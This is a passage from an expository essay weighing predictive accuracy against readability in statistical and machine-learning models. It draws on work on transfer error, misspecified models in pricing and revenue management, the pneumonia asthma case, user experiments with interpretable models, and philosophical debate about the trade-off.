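Here ℓ is a linear formula that holds in both settings, and g is everything it leaves out, such as curves, thresholds and interactions. Suppose each model has learned all it can from the old setting, so that the flexible model predicts ℓ + g_s and the linear model predicts ℓ. In the new setting, the flexible model is off by g_t − g_s and the linear model by g_t. Write ‖g‖² for the average of g(X)², and ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ for the average of the product of the two patterns. The difference in mean squared error is then

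flexible − linear = ‖g_t − g_s‖² − ‖g_t‖² = ‖g_s‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩.

Noise adds the same amount to both models' errors, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The flexible model's error minus the linear model's is ‖g_s‖² − 2⟨g_s, g_t⟩, where g_s is the pattern the flexible model learned and g_t is the true pattern under the new conditions. The share of the learned pattern that carries over is A = ⟨g_s, g_t⟩ / ‖g_s‖², and the linear model predicts better when A is below one half.

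Suppose the learned pattern has a squared size of 1. If 40 percent of the pattern carries over, the flexible model's error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 higher than the linear model's. If 70 percent carries over, the flexible model's error is 0.4 lower. Its error is 1 higher if the pattern vanishes and 3 higher if the pattern reverses.

The threshold is one half because the comparison allows only two options, using the whole learned pattern or none of it. If an analyst kept a fraction c of the pattern, the model's error would differ from the linear model's by (c² − 2cA)‖g_s‖², which is lowest at c = A. With A at 0.4, keeping 40 percent of the pattern gives an error 0.16‖g_s‖² below the linear model's. A partly flexible model can therefore do better than either extreme, but the analyst needs some idea of A to choose c. Held-out cases from the old setting give no information about A, since the whole pattern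 carries over to them. Lin and colleagues recommend holding out entire hospitals, regions or years for testing.

With finite data, the flexible model usually has the larger estimation error, which raises the threshold to

1/2 + (V_F − V_L) / (2‖g_s‖²),

where V_F and V_L are the average estimation errors of the flexible and linear models. If these are 0.3 and 0.1, a pattern of squared size 1 has to carry over by more than 60 percent to be worth using. This formula assumes that the estimation errors are unrelated to the patterns in the new setting, which Lin and colleagues call a strong simplification.

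The proposition also assumes that the features have the same distribution in both settings, that g is uncorrelated with every linear formula, and that the linear part stays the same. If the linear part changes from ℓ_s to ℓ_t, both models' errors rise by ‖ℓ_t − ℓ_s‖². The difference between their errors doesn't change, but the linear model may now be badly wrong. For example, if a policy reversed the effect of a risk factor, the linear model would get the direction of that effect wrong.

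Lin and colleagues think nonlinear patterns may often be unstable because models rely on stand-ins for things nobody recorded. Suppose doctors at one hospital order a certain scan for young patients only when they look very ill. A flexible model can learn that the scan is a bad sign in the young and means little in the old. This interaction is useless at a hospital that scans everyone. A linear model would also be affected, because it will have learned that scans are a bad sign on average. The proposition applies if the instability lies mainly in the nonlinear part, but it provides no evidence of how often that is true.

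Poor measurement also weakens the nonlinear patterns that a flexible model can exploit. If a patient's true state and recorded test result are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.5, a linear effect of the true state appears in the records at half its strength, a quadratic effect at a quarter and a cubic effect at an eighth. The flexible model therefore has a smaller advantage in the original setting to offset the risk that conditions will change.

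### Equal weights

An older argument for simple rules goes further. In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes defended "improper" linear models, whose weights are not estimated from the data. The usual example puts all the features on the same scale and adds them up. Lin and colleagues explain that equal weights can predict better than estimated ones when the estimation errors are larger than the true differences between the weights.

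For instance, suppose five uncorrelated, standardised features have true weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the noise has variance 1. Giving every feature the average weight of 0.3 produces an approximation error of 0.10, the sum of the squared differences from the true weights. With n cases, estimating a single common weight adds an error of about 1/n, while estimating all five separately adds about 5/n. Equal weights therefore predict better when there are fewer than roughly 40 cases.

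This advantage doesn't depend on any change in conditions, but a change can extend it. Suppose the weights in a new setting are reversed, running from 0.5 down to 0.1. An analyst who had learned the old weights perfectly would have an excess error of 0.40, while equal weights would still have 0.10. The proposition gives the same answer if we replace the linear part with the common weight and g with the differences between weights. The learned differences have a squared size of 0.10 and reverse completely, so using them adds 3 × 0.10 = 0.30 to the excess error. The argument therefore applies to any detail a model could leave out, whether or not the detail is a curve.

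The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton also relied on the balance between bias and variance when they argued in 2009 for rules of thumb that ignore part of the available information.

Fixed formulas have often matched or beaten clinicians' judgement, but this research supports linear models less than it may appear to. Lin and colleagues attribute the formulas' performance to consistency, and nonlinear formulas also produce the same answer for the same case every time. The paper also cites a more relevant comparison, a 2019 review of clinical prediction studies, which found that machine learning did not consistently outperform logistic regression.

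### Testing models on new groups of people

*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) measures how well models predict in a new setting. Its data come from 14 papers and cover 44 groups of experimental participants. Each participant considered lotteries with two possible prizes and, for each lottery, named the certain sum they found equally attractive. The models predicted this sum from the prizes and their probabilities.

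Andrews and colleagues compared two black boxes (a random forest and a kernel method) with two economic models. The version of expected utility theory they used has one adjustable parameter, which describes how strongly people dislike risk. Cumulative prospect theory has four, and it allows for the possibility that people misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains.

When the training and test data came from the same group, both black boxes had lower errors than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were small. Prospect theory's error was on average only 6 percent higher than the forest's. Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and tested it on another. They divided each model's error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted to the test group itself.

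| Model | 5th percentile of relative error | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

Prospect theory and the random forest both transferred almost perfectly in favourable pairings of groups, but the forest did far worse in unfavourable ones. In a further comparison, the forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's but rarely much lower.

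The forest's errors seem to have come from unfamiliar lotteries rather than from having learned quirks of the people in the training group. A second test compared thirty groups from one international study, in which the people differed from country to country but nearly all faced the same 27 lotteries. Among these groups, the ranges of transfer errors for the different methods were indistinguishable.

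Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with models trained on a single answer. Someone values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained on this answer predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility theory uses the answer to estimate how much the person dislikes risk. The next lottery pays $20 with a probability of 10 percent and $10 otherwise, and the person values it at $11. Expected utility theory predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3, which is less than the smallest possible prize.

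A few unusual groups probably account for much of the gap. In three of the 44 groups, the prizes never varied. When one of these three supplied the training data, the forest's error was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times in other pairings. Such pairings make up 129 of the 1,892 possible, or 7 percent, enough to strongly affect the 95th percentile. Training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap. Much of the forest's weakness therefore comes from training data that cover too little of the range of lotteries, and more varied data can partly reduce it.

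The experiment is better evidence that the right structure helps a model transfer than that simplicity does. Andrews and colleagues point out that prospect theory can approximate many different patterns of response to two-prize lotteries, so it isn't much less flexible than the black boxes. A simple model of the wrong shape can transfer very badly. In the parabola example, the excess error of the line fitted to X between 0 and 1 rises from 0.006 to 1.34 when it is used to predict for X between −1 and 0. A random forest trained on the same data would predict roughly zero throughout the new range, for an excess error of about 0.2, while a formula that included X² would still be right.

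Under covariate shift, whether a model's form holds outside the training data matters more than whether the model is simple or flexible. When the relationship between inputs and outcome changes, which model predicts better depends on which part of the relationship changes. Accuracy on cases from the old setting is not enough to determine whether the form will hold or which part of the relationship will change.

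### How an airline can learn the wrong lesson

Even when conditions are stable, decisions based on a model can change the model's data. Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, describe how this happens in airline booking. An airline with two fares must decide how many seats to protect, or keep back for customers who will pay the full fare. If the discount fare is 70 percent of the full fare, the last protected seat should have a 70 percent chance of selling, so the standard rule sets the protection level at the 30th percentile of full-fare demand.

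In their example, the plane has 100 seats. The manager believes that an average of 75 discount customers book first, followed by an average of 75 full-fare customers. In fact there are three kinds of customer, averaging 50 each. The first group to book will buy only discount tickets. The second group would pay the full fare but will take a discount ticket if one is left. The last group will buy only full-fare tickets. The best protection level is 95 seats, but the manager's model gives 70.

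This mistake is modest at first. With the full fare as the unit of money, protecting 95 seats earns about 96 per flight and protecting 70 earns about 91. But the manager then tries to improve the model by treating each flight's full-fare sales as a measurement of full-fare demand:

1. With 70 seats protected, discount customers fill the other 30, so full-fare sales cannot exceed 70.
2. An updating method that looks for the 30th percentile lowers the level after a flight whose sales did not exceed it, and raises it otherwise. Here it can practically only lower the level.
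3. A lower level leaves fewer seats to sell at the full fare, so recorded sales fall further. Once discount tickets are still available when the flexible customers arrive, those customers stop paying the full fare.

In simulations that began with all the seats protected, the level fell until the airline protected no seats, which is the worst possible level. Revenue is then about 71 per flight, about 20 less than the manager would have earned by never updating the model.

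Counting the customers the airline turns away does not always prevent this spiral, because flexible customers who bought discount tickets don't appear as full-fare demand. A more flexible forecasting method would not help either. The manager could estimate the distribution of recorded sales perfectly and still go wrong, because the model treats full-fare demand as fixed when it depends on how many discount tickets are available.

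### Beliefs that fit the data they produce

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe where such a process can come to rest. They prove that if people keep acting on a misspecified model and updating it by Bayes' rule, and their behaviour settles down, it settles at a point that meets two conditions. The actions are the best ones according to the model, and the model is the one in its class that best fits the data those actions produce. Esponda and Pouzo measure fit by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as Berk's theorem does, but weight it by how often each action occurs:

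K(σ, θ) = Σ σ(x) E( log( true probability of Y given x / model θ's probability of Y given x ) ),

where σ(x) is the frequency of action x and the sum runs over all actions. An action that nobody takes has no weight, so the model can be badly wrong about it without losing any fit.

A false belief can survive indefinitely in this way. Esponda and Pouzo analyse Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's story of an instructor who criticises poor performances and praises good ones. Suppose neither has any effect and each performance is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. Below-average performances have a mean of −0.8 and the performances that follow them have a mean of zero, so criticism seems to raise performance by 0.8. Praise seems to lower it by the same amount. An instructor whose model leaves out this regression to the mean starts to criticise some above-average performances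 too, and criticism again seems to work in the new data.

In other cases, every available action produces data that makes another action look better. Esponda and Pouzo imagine a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 or 20. The monopolist believes that sales follow a − bx at price x, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. These ranges exclude the true values, a = 42 and b = 4.

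If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3x. It matches sales at that price exactly but predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10, so the monopolist raises the price. If the monopolist always charges 10, every line that fits predicts higher revenue at 2. The only equilibrium is to charge 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other. The best-fitting line is then 40 − (10/3)x, which predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price. Actual average revenue is also 66.7, about 2 percent less than the monopolist would earn by always charging 2.

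A wrong model can also lead to the right action. In another of their examples, people decide how hard to work under a progressive income tax. Suppose the tax on an income of z thousand dollars is z²/400 thousand. At an income of 100 thousand, the average rate is 25 percent and the rate on the next dollar is 50 percent. If the model treats tax as a fixed percentage of income, workers mistake the average rate for the rate on extra income and work too hard. If their cost of effort is also z²/400 thousand, they aim for an income of 133 thousand when the best choice is 100 thousand. A straight line that need not pass through zero is also the wrong model of this tax. But with normally distributed variation in income, its slope equals the average rate on extra income near the chosen level, which is all workers need to know about the tax to make the right choice.

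### When experimenting does not help

Trying different actions may not protect a decision maker from false beliefs. In Thompson sampling, a common method of experimenting, the decision maker draws one model at random in each period, with each model's chance equal to its current probability, and takes the action that is best under that model. The decision maker then uses the result to update the probabilities. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, worked out the long-run behavior of this method when there are two models, both wrong, with different best actions.

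The outcome depends on which model fits the data better after each action. One of their applications is a monopolist who is unsure how high demand is and is wrong about how quickly sales fall as the price rises. Suppose the high-demand model predicts sales of 12 − p at price p, and the low-demand model predicts 8 − p. Their recommended prices are 6 and 4, respectively. At a price of 6 they predict sales of 6 and 2, and at a price of 4 they predict 8 and 4. The table shows three possibilities for the true demand.

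| True average sales | Sales at price 6 | Sales at price 4 | Long-run price | Revenue at 6 | Revenue at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 − 0.5p | 4.5, favours high-demand model | 5.5, favours low-demand model | 6 or 4 for ever, depending on chance | 27 | 22 |
| 16.5 − 2p | 4.5, favours high-demand model | 8.5, favours high-demand model | 6 for ever | 27 | 34 |
| 15 − 2p | 3, favours low-demand model | 7, favours high-demand model | Keeps switching | 18 | 28 |

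Dai and colleagues call the pattern in the top row self-confirming. Each model's recommended price produces data that support it, so a few lucky or unlucky periods at the start can fix the price permanently. If the monopolist settles on 4, it earns 5 less per period than it would by charging 6.

In the middle row, the high-demand model fits better at both prices and eventually replaces the other model. It leads to the worse of the two prices, so the monopolist loses 7 per period. Dai and colleagues list no loss for this case, but that is correct only when the better-fitting model also leads to the better action.

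In the bottom row, charging the price that either model recommends produces evidence for the other model. Sales at a price of 6 are lower than the high-demand model predicts, so the monopolist comes to favour a price of 4. Sales at 4 are then higher than the low-demand model predicts. With these numbers, the evidence balances when the monopolist charges each price half the time. Average revenue is then 23 instead of 28, and collecting more data does not end the switching. An observer might wrongly conclude that demand was unstable.

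### How a wrong demand curve can find the best price

These failures are not inevitable. Besbes and Zeevi (2012), in *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing*, prove that a seller who wrongly assumes that demand is linear can still reach the price with the highest revenue. The seller's method works in stages:

1. Charge the current estimate of the best price, p, for a number of periods, and then a slightly different price, p + δ, for the same number.
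2. Fit a straight line, α − βp, to the sales from this stage only.
3. Take the price that would be best if the line were correct, α/(2β), as the new estimate, and start again.

Let λ(p) be true average sales at price p. When δ is small and the seller observes enough sales to average out the noise, the fitted line touches the true curve at the current price and has nearly the same slope, λ′(p). The next price is then

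p/2 − λ(p) / (2λ′(p)).

If the price stops changing, it must equal this expression, so λ(p) + pλ′(p) = 0. The left side is the derivative of true revenue, pλ(p), so the seller has found the price that maximizes true revenue. The line has the right height and slope at that price, though it may be far wrong at others.

If average sales are e^(−p/2), the best price is 2 and the formula for the next price becomes p/2 + 1, so each stage halves the distance to the best price. A seller who starts at 4.50 moves to 3.25, then 2.63, 2.31 and 2.16.

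With real sales the seller has to reduce δ gradually. If δ stays large, the line measures the slope over too wide a range, and if it shrinks too quickly, noise hides the difference in sales between the two prices. Besbes and Zeevi use longer and longer stages and set δ to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of periods at each price. Total regret after T periods is then at most of order (log T)²√T. Even a seller who knew that demand was linear could not in general keep regret below order √T, so assuming the wrong curve adds very little to the rate at which regret grows.

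In the simulations, sellers using the linear model earned 80 to 97 percent of the highest possible revenue over 1,000 periods when demand was not linear, and 87 to 95 percent when it was linear. The percentage depended on how noisy sales were and how widely the sellers varied their prices.

According to Besbes and Zeevi, the model must be able to adjust both its intercept and its slope. If the seller fixes the intercept and estimates only the slope, the price can settle only where true sales are half the intercept. In the example above, even an intercept of 1, the true demand at a price of zero, leads to a price of 1.39 and loses 6 percent of revenue. With some demand curves, the price never settles. Dai and colleagues' monopolist has a similar problem, because both of its models have the same wrong slope, which no data can correct.

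The seller must also learn from prices close to the current best estimate. If all the experiments took place at prices of 1 and 4, the line through those two points would lead to a price of 2.43 however many sales the seller recorded. Using all past sales can cause the same problem. In simulations with this demand curve and a starting price of 4.50, sellers who fitted the line to their whole history most often charged about 2.75 after 10,000 periods, which lost them about 5 percent of revenue. Old data from distant prices kept the line's slope different from the true slope at the best price. A seller with a correctly specified model would have had no reason to discard those data.

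The proof covers one product with a single price for all customers, stable demand, and a demand curve that does not bend too sharply. It also requires that the seller can vary the price in small steps. A doctor choosing whether to operate cannot try a slightly different action. A rule that depends on many features would need suitable experiments for each kind of case.

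## What a readable rule adds to a decision

Advocates of readable models claim four benefits in return for any lost accuracy: experts can find errors in the model, users can combine its output with what they know, people can contest decisions about them, and workers can apply the rule without a computer. A model may provide one of these benefits without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

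### An error that test accuracy could not reveal

In the mid-1990s, a research project used machine learning to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway, and *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains why.

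A less accurate program that learned readable rules had found that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. This was true in the records because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, asthmatic patients are at much higher risk.

The models estimated E(Y | X = x), the average outcome under the care that such patients used to receive. A hospital deciding whom to send home needs the average outcome if such patients go home. These averages differ most where doctors had recognised a danger and acted on it.

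Tests on held-out patients cannot reveal this mistake, and more data of the same kind would not help, because those patients received the same care. Suppose 5 percent of asthmatic patients died in the records, but 20 percent would die if treated at home. On the asthmatic patients in the test set, a model that predicts 5 percent has a mean squared error of 0.0475. A model that predicts 20 percent, the figure the hospital needs, has an error of 0.07. The dangerous model therefore scores better on the test. If the hospital uses it to send asthmatic patients home, their death rate rises fourfold.

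Whether the asthma pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. In *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) says a model with this pattern is good for a health insurer, which can assume patients will receive the usual care, but needs repair before it guides treatment.

The project's researchers could also have repaired the neural networks, for instance by retraining them without asthmatic patients. They rejected them because nobody could tell what similar patterns the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received unusually aggressive care, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern as well, but because the model was readable, an analyst could easily find the negative weight and correct it.

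Caruana and colleagues later fitted a generalised additive model, with ten added terms for pairs of features, to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so in this case the readable model was no less accurate. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, and also lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed these two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma pattern. The odd curve for heart rate revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because the records coded every normal rate as zero.

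Finding errors this way depends on what the reader already knows. The asthma pattern stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge, but a false pattern that sounded plausible might have gone unnoticed. For example, the fitted risk jumps at age 67. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain this, but they cannot tell whether the jump is real.

The repair also requires judgement. Deleting the asthma term removes the false reduction in risk but does not account for the extra danger that asthmatic patients face at home. The records contain too little about asthmatic patients treated at home to show how large that danger is.

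A readable model can also be too large to check in full. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to check. A second model, for predicting hospital readmission, has more than 4,000. Caruana and colleagues illustrate it with the six most important terms for each of three patients, but a reader who checks only those terms could easily miss an error in the others.

The case is strong evidence that a readable model can reveal a dangerous error that accuracy figures don't show. It does not measure how many lives readability saved, because no hospital sent patients home based on the neural networks' predictions.

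### Following a model and correcting it

The pneumonia researchers could study their model at length, but a doctor or loan officer usually sees one case at a time and must decide whether to accept the prediction. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2018) tested whether seeing a model's workings helps people make that decision. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

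In the main comparison, the model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model. This design separates the benefit of readability from any loss of accuracy.

The two-feature model added $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues exploited the large bathroom weight by inventing a small apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000, which was far too much, so a careful user should have lowered the estimate.

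| Experiment | People | What was new | Following the model on ordinary apartments | Correcting it on the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | No difference | Worse with visible workings |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | No difference | Worse with visible workings |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate first | No difference | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about the odd layout | Not a main test | Worse with visible workings, but no difference with the warning |

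The second column from the right compares the readable two-feature model with the opaque eight-feature one. In the first experiment, people said they were slightly more confident in the readable model, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the people using it. They did better with its help than without it, but would have done better still by copying its predictions.

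Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this, because a short warning removed the disadvantage. Showing all eight coefficients seems to have been worst, because people who saw them made the largest errors on ordinary apartments in the first two experiments. The researchers had used the coefficients to design the trap, yet seeing them did not help users notice it. A readable model may therefore help its developers find errors without helping its users do the same.

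These results may not carry over to professionals. In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz object that such experiments typically use lay people without proper incentives, and that information overload may fade as users get used to a model. Participants in the apartment experiments received a flat fee and saw at most a couple of dozen apartments.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a generalised additive model, and paid them a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. About half of them were shown the model's curves. Seeing the curves did not significantly increase people's willingness to use the model. People who saw them made slightly smaller errors, but that difference was not significant either. The model's average error was about 80 bicycles, and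 only 68 of the 280 people did better. Letting people adjust the predictions had a clearer effect on whether they chose to use the model.

Professionals may benefit more. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, a 2025 study, tested assistance in detecting arousals, which are brief awakenings during sleep. Compared with opaque assistance, transparent assistance improved a score combining missed events and false alarms by 18 percent on average, and by about 30 percent when people used it for quality control. Counts of arousals did not improve significantly. However, the study tested explanations of a detection system, not a rule that a clinician could read in full.

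Other recent results are mixed. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), 42 people who received insights into a deliberately weakened model reduced its average error from 121 to 99. People can therefore correct a model in some conditions, but everyone received these insights, so the improvement may not come from transparency. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested models that first detect features people can name. Letting users correct those features did not significantly improve accuracy, and it sometimes led to too much trust.

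Collecting people's judgements before they see the model's may be better. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people who had received AI advice with explanations. Combining independent human and AI judgements was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explanations added nothing to plain AI advice, while combining independent judgements raised accuracy by three percentage points. The method did worse on fake hotel reviews, which people working alone could barely distinguish from real ones. In the apartment experiments, too, the disadvantage of showing people the model's workings disappeared when they gave their own estimates first.

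### Combining a prediction with other knowledge

A user often knows something that the model leaves out. The COMPAS rearrest score, for example, leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A judge who thinks the score already includes the charge may not consider the charge separately. If the formula were published, the judge could see the omission and allow for it.

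The user also needs to know where the prediction came from, because the same prediction can justify opposite actions. *2-Step Agent* (Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the patients in the training data received minimal treatment, heavy treatment may extend this patient's life. If they received the heaviest treatment available, palliative care is the better choice.

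Nyberg and colleagues simulate a perfectly rational doctor who learns from such predictions in two steps. She first uses the prediction to update her beliefs about past patients and about the effect of treatment. She then chooses the treatment that is best according to her new beliefs. In the simulation, survival in months is

Y = 12 − 0.1 × weight + e × dose + noise,

where the true value of e is 1, so ten extra units of the drug add ten months. The doctor gives 20 units instead of 10 if she expects a gain of more than five months. She knows every number in the formula except e.

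Past patients who weighed 80 received 12 units on average, so the model predicts 12 − 8 + 12 = 16 months for a new patient of that weight. A doctor who knows the past dose can work backwards from 16 and find that e is 1, even if her initial estimate was wrong. In this case, the model improves her decisions.

Now suppose she wrongly believes that the past dose was 30 units. A prediction of 16 months then implies that 30e equals 12, so she concludes that e is only 0.4. She expects ten extra units to add four months and gives the lower dose, and the patient loses ten months. Without the model, she would have relied on her original, correct belief about e and given the higher dose. Nyberg and colleagues find the same kind of harm in their simulation, which, unlike this calculation, includes the doctor's uncertainty about past doses. When they used a misspecified model, a line forced through zero,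 even a moderately wrong belief about patients' weights could be harmful.

The doctor in the simulation sees only the prediction, but she would avoid this mistake if she also saw the fitted line. Past doses rose by 0.125 units for each unit of weight, so the line's slope is 0.125e − 0.1, whatever the average dose was. She can infer from a slope of 0.025 that e is 1. A readable model can therefore help a rational user a great deal, but only if she knows how doctors used to adjust the dose to a patient's weight. Documentation of past treatment would prevent the same mistake even if the model were opaque.

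Real users do not update their beliefs so perfectly, and Nyberg and colleagues used only simulated data. But the same problem arose in the pneumonia case, where the weight on asthma looked wrong and only someone who knew about intensive care could explain it.

### Contesting a decision and applying a rule by hand

Someone who wants to challenge a decision can begin by checking the data. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of COMPAS forms, which have 130 or more inputs, will contain at least one error. The three-rule list that Rudin proposes needs only sex, age and the number of prior offences, so about 3 percent of forms would contain an error, and a defendant could check all three in a minute. Rudin reports that typing errors have sometimes determined who gets bail, and argues that this is unfair because identical people may receive different decisions.

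The comparison exaggerates the difference in wrong decisions, because an error in one of 130 inputs will often leave the decision unchanged, while an error in one of three is more likely to change it. Much of the benefit also comes from publishing the rule, since a secret rule with three inputs would be nearly as hard to contest as COMPAS.

An after-the-fact explanation of a black box is a weaker basis for challenging a decision than a readable rule. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that their model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS might not use race, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and could produce the same pattern. A defendant who relied on the journalists' model might therefore challenge a calculation that COMPAS doesn't make. The defendant could still object to the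 score's effects on different groups, which anyone can measure without reading the model.

Zhang's comparison of lost profit with possible fines covers only the firm's risk, not the legal value of an explanation. None of the user experiments measured whether people given readable decisions win more justified appeals. The claim that readable rules make decisions easier to contest therefore rests mainly on argument and on examples such as the typing errors.

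The evidence is more direct for applying a rule without a computer. In the apartment experiments, people who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's predictions. In a pilot study, people shown this formula moved their own estimates towards the model's predictions before seeing them, which suggests they had learned the formula. People who saw all eight coefficients were the worst at guessing, so a visible formula also has to be short. These results are encouraging for field workers who need a rule they can remember, although guessing prices online differs from applying a rule correctly in a busy clinic.

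A short rule may also limit what its users learn. *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* (Guan, Raman and Fang, 2026) models a doctor who learns how much a test result matters only by seeing it. If an AI system always recommends chest X-rays and blood cultures, the doctor never learns how much weight to give oxygen levels. A rule that always uses the same two or three measurements could have the same effect, though the paper covers recommended tests, not readable rules.

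### How to weigh accuracy against readability

Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for readable models, for three main reasons. Explanations of black boxes are unreliable, since an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. People make more mistakes with opaque models, both when entering data and when combining a score with other facts. Finally, readable models seldom predict worse on the kind of data these decisions use. The best reply is that this last premise sometimes fails. The readable system for placing kidneys had a 9 percent higher cost than boosted trees, and lower accuracy harms patients whether or not anybody reads the rules. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes problem might require a black box, but reports never having encountered one.

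The philosopher Alex John London reached nearly the opposite conclusion about medicine in 2019. As Fazelpour explains, London holds that accurate and reliable decisions matter more to patients than understanding how a tool works. London adds that there are other ways to achieve many of the goals of interpretability. For example, testing a tool on varied groups of patients may improve safety more than simplifying it would.

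The pneumonia case is the hardest test of London's position, because the neural networks predicted deaths in the records better than the other models did and could still have been dangerous. A defender of London can answer that accuracy on old records is the wrong proof, and that a trial in which hospitals acted on the predictions would have measured the harm to asthmatic patients directly. But some of those patients might have died in the trial, and reading the model revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk. Accuracy is therefore a good reason to use an opaque tool only if it has been shown for the decisions the tool will change, and even then it helps to look for errors before the trial begins.

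Fazelpour objects to London that accuracy is a property of the whole decision process, which usually includes a doctor. Suppose an opaque model is right in 90 cases out of 100, and doctors catch one of its ten errors. Suppose also that a readable model is right in 88, and doctors catch five of its twelve errors. If doctors leave correct predictions alone, the readable model leads to 93 correct decisions and the opaque one to 91, even though the readable model is less accurate on its own.

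This is possible, but in the apartment experiments people who saw the model's workings caught fewer errors and made many good predictions worse. Fazelpour warns against concluding too much from such failures, since failing with a poor explanation does not show that understanding a model has no value. That is fair, but a hospital that gives up accuracy in the hope of better teamwork should measure whether the teamwork improves.

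Fazelpour argues more broadly that a formal trade-off between two properties of a model does not always mean that two values conflict. One reason is that the outcome a model predicts may be a poor proxy for what people care about. In one American case, developers used healthcare spending as a measure of need, although it was an especially unreliable measure for Black patients. Predicting spending more accurately would not necessarily have identified the patients in need any better. Another reason is that conditions change. An update can make a model more accurate overall but less accurate in the cases where users had learned to trust it. Fazelpour does not deny that values can conflict, but argues that the formal trade-off is a poor guide to when they do.

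Grote and Buchholz go further and argue that people can often settle the matter without appealing to moral values. In their analysis, a trade-off is real only if nobody can have both goods in full and the choice is hard because each option is better than the other in some respects.

The first condition fails when a readable model is as accurate as any other, which Rudin says is common for tables with meaningful columns. It may also fail later, if researchers learn which parts of an opaque model matter and build a simpler one. The second condition fails when one good clearly matters more than the other. For example, AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, produces hypotheses that laboratories can test, so researchers should choose the most accurate version.

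This argument works best where little is at stake, as in predicting protein structures, where an error wastes a laboratory's time. It is weaker in medicine, where a wrong diagnosis harms a patient. For medical images, Grote and Buchholz recommend networks that compare parts of a mammogram with typical examples, and report that these networks are nearly as accurate as the best available. Someone still has to decide whether that is accurate enough, which depends on how bad it is to miss a tumour. Grote and Buchholz accept that some cases may have no purely epistemic solution.

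Kidney placement is probably such a case. Researchers can measure from data how many more mistakes the readable rules make, and they could run a trial to see whether surgeons correct some of them. But how much each mistake matters depends on β, which is a judgement about fairness to patients higher on the list. Courts make a similar judgement when they decide how much accuracy to give up so that defendants can check their own scores.
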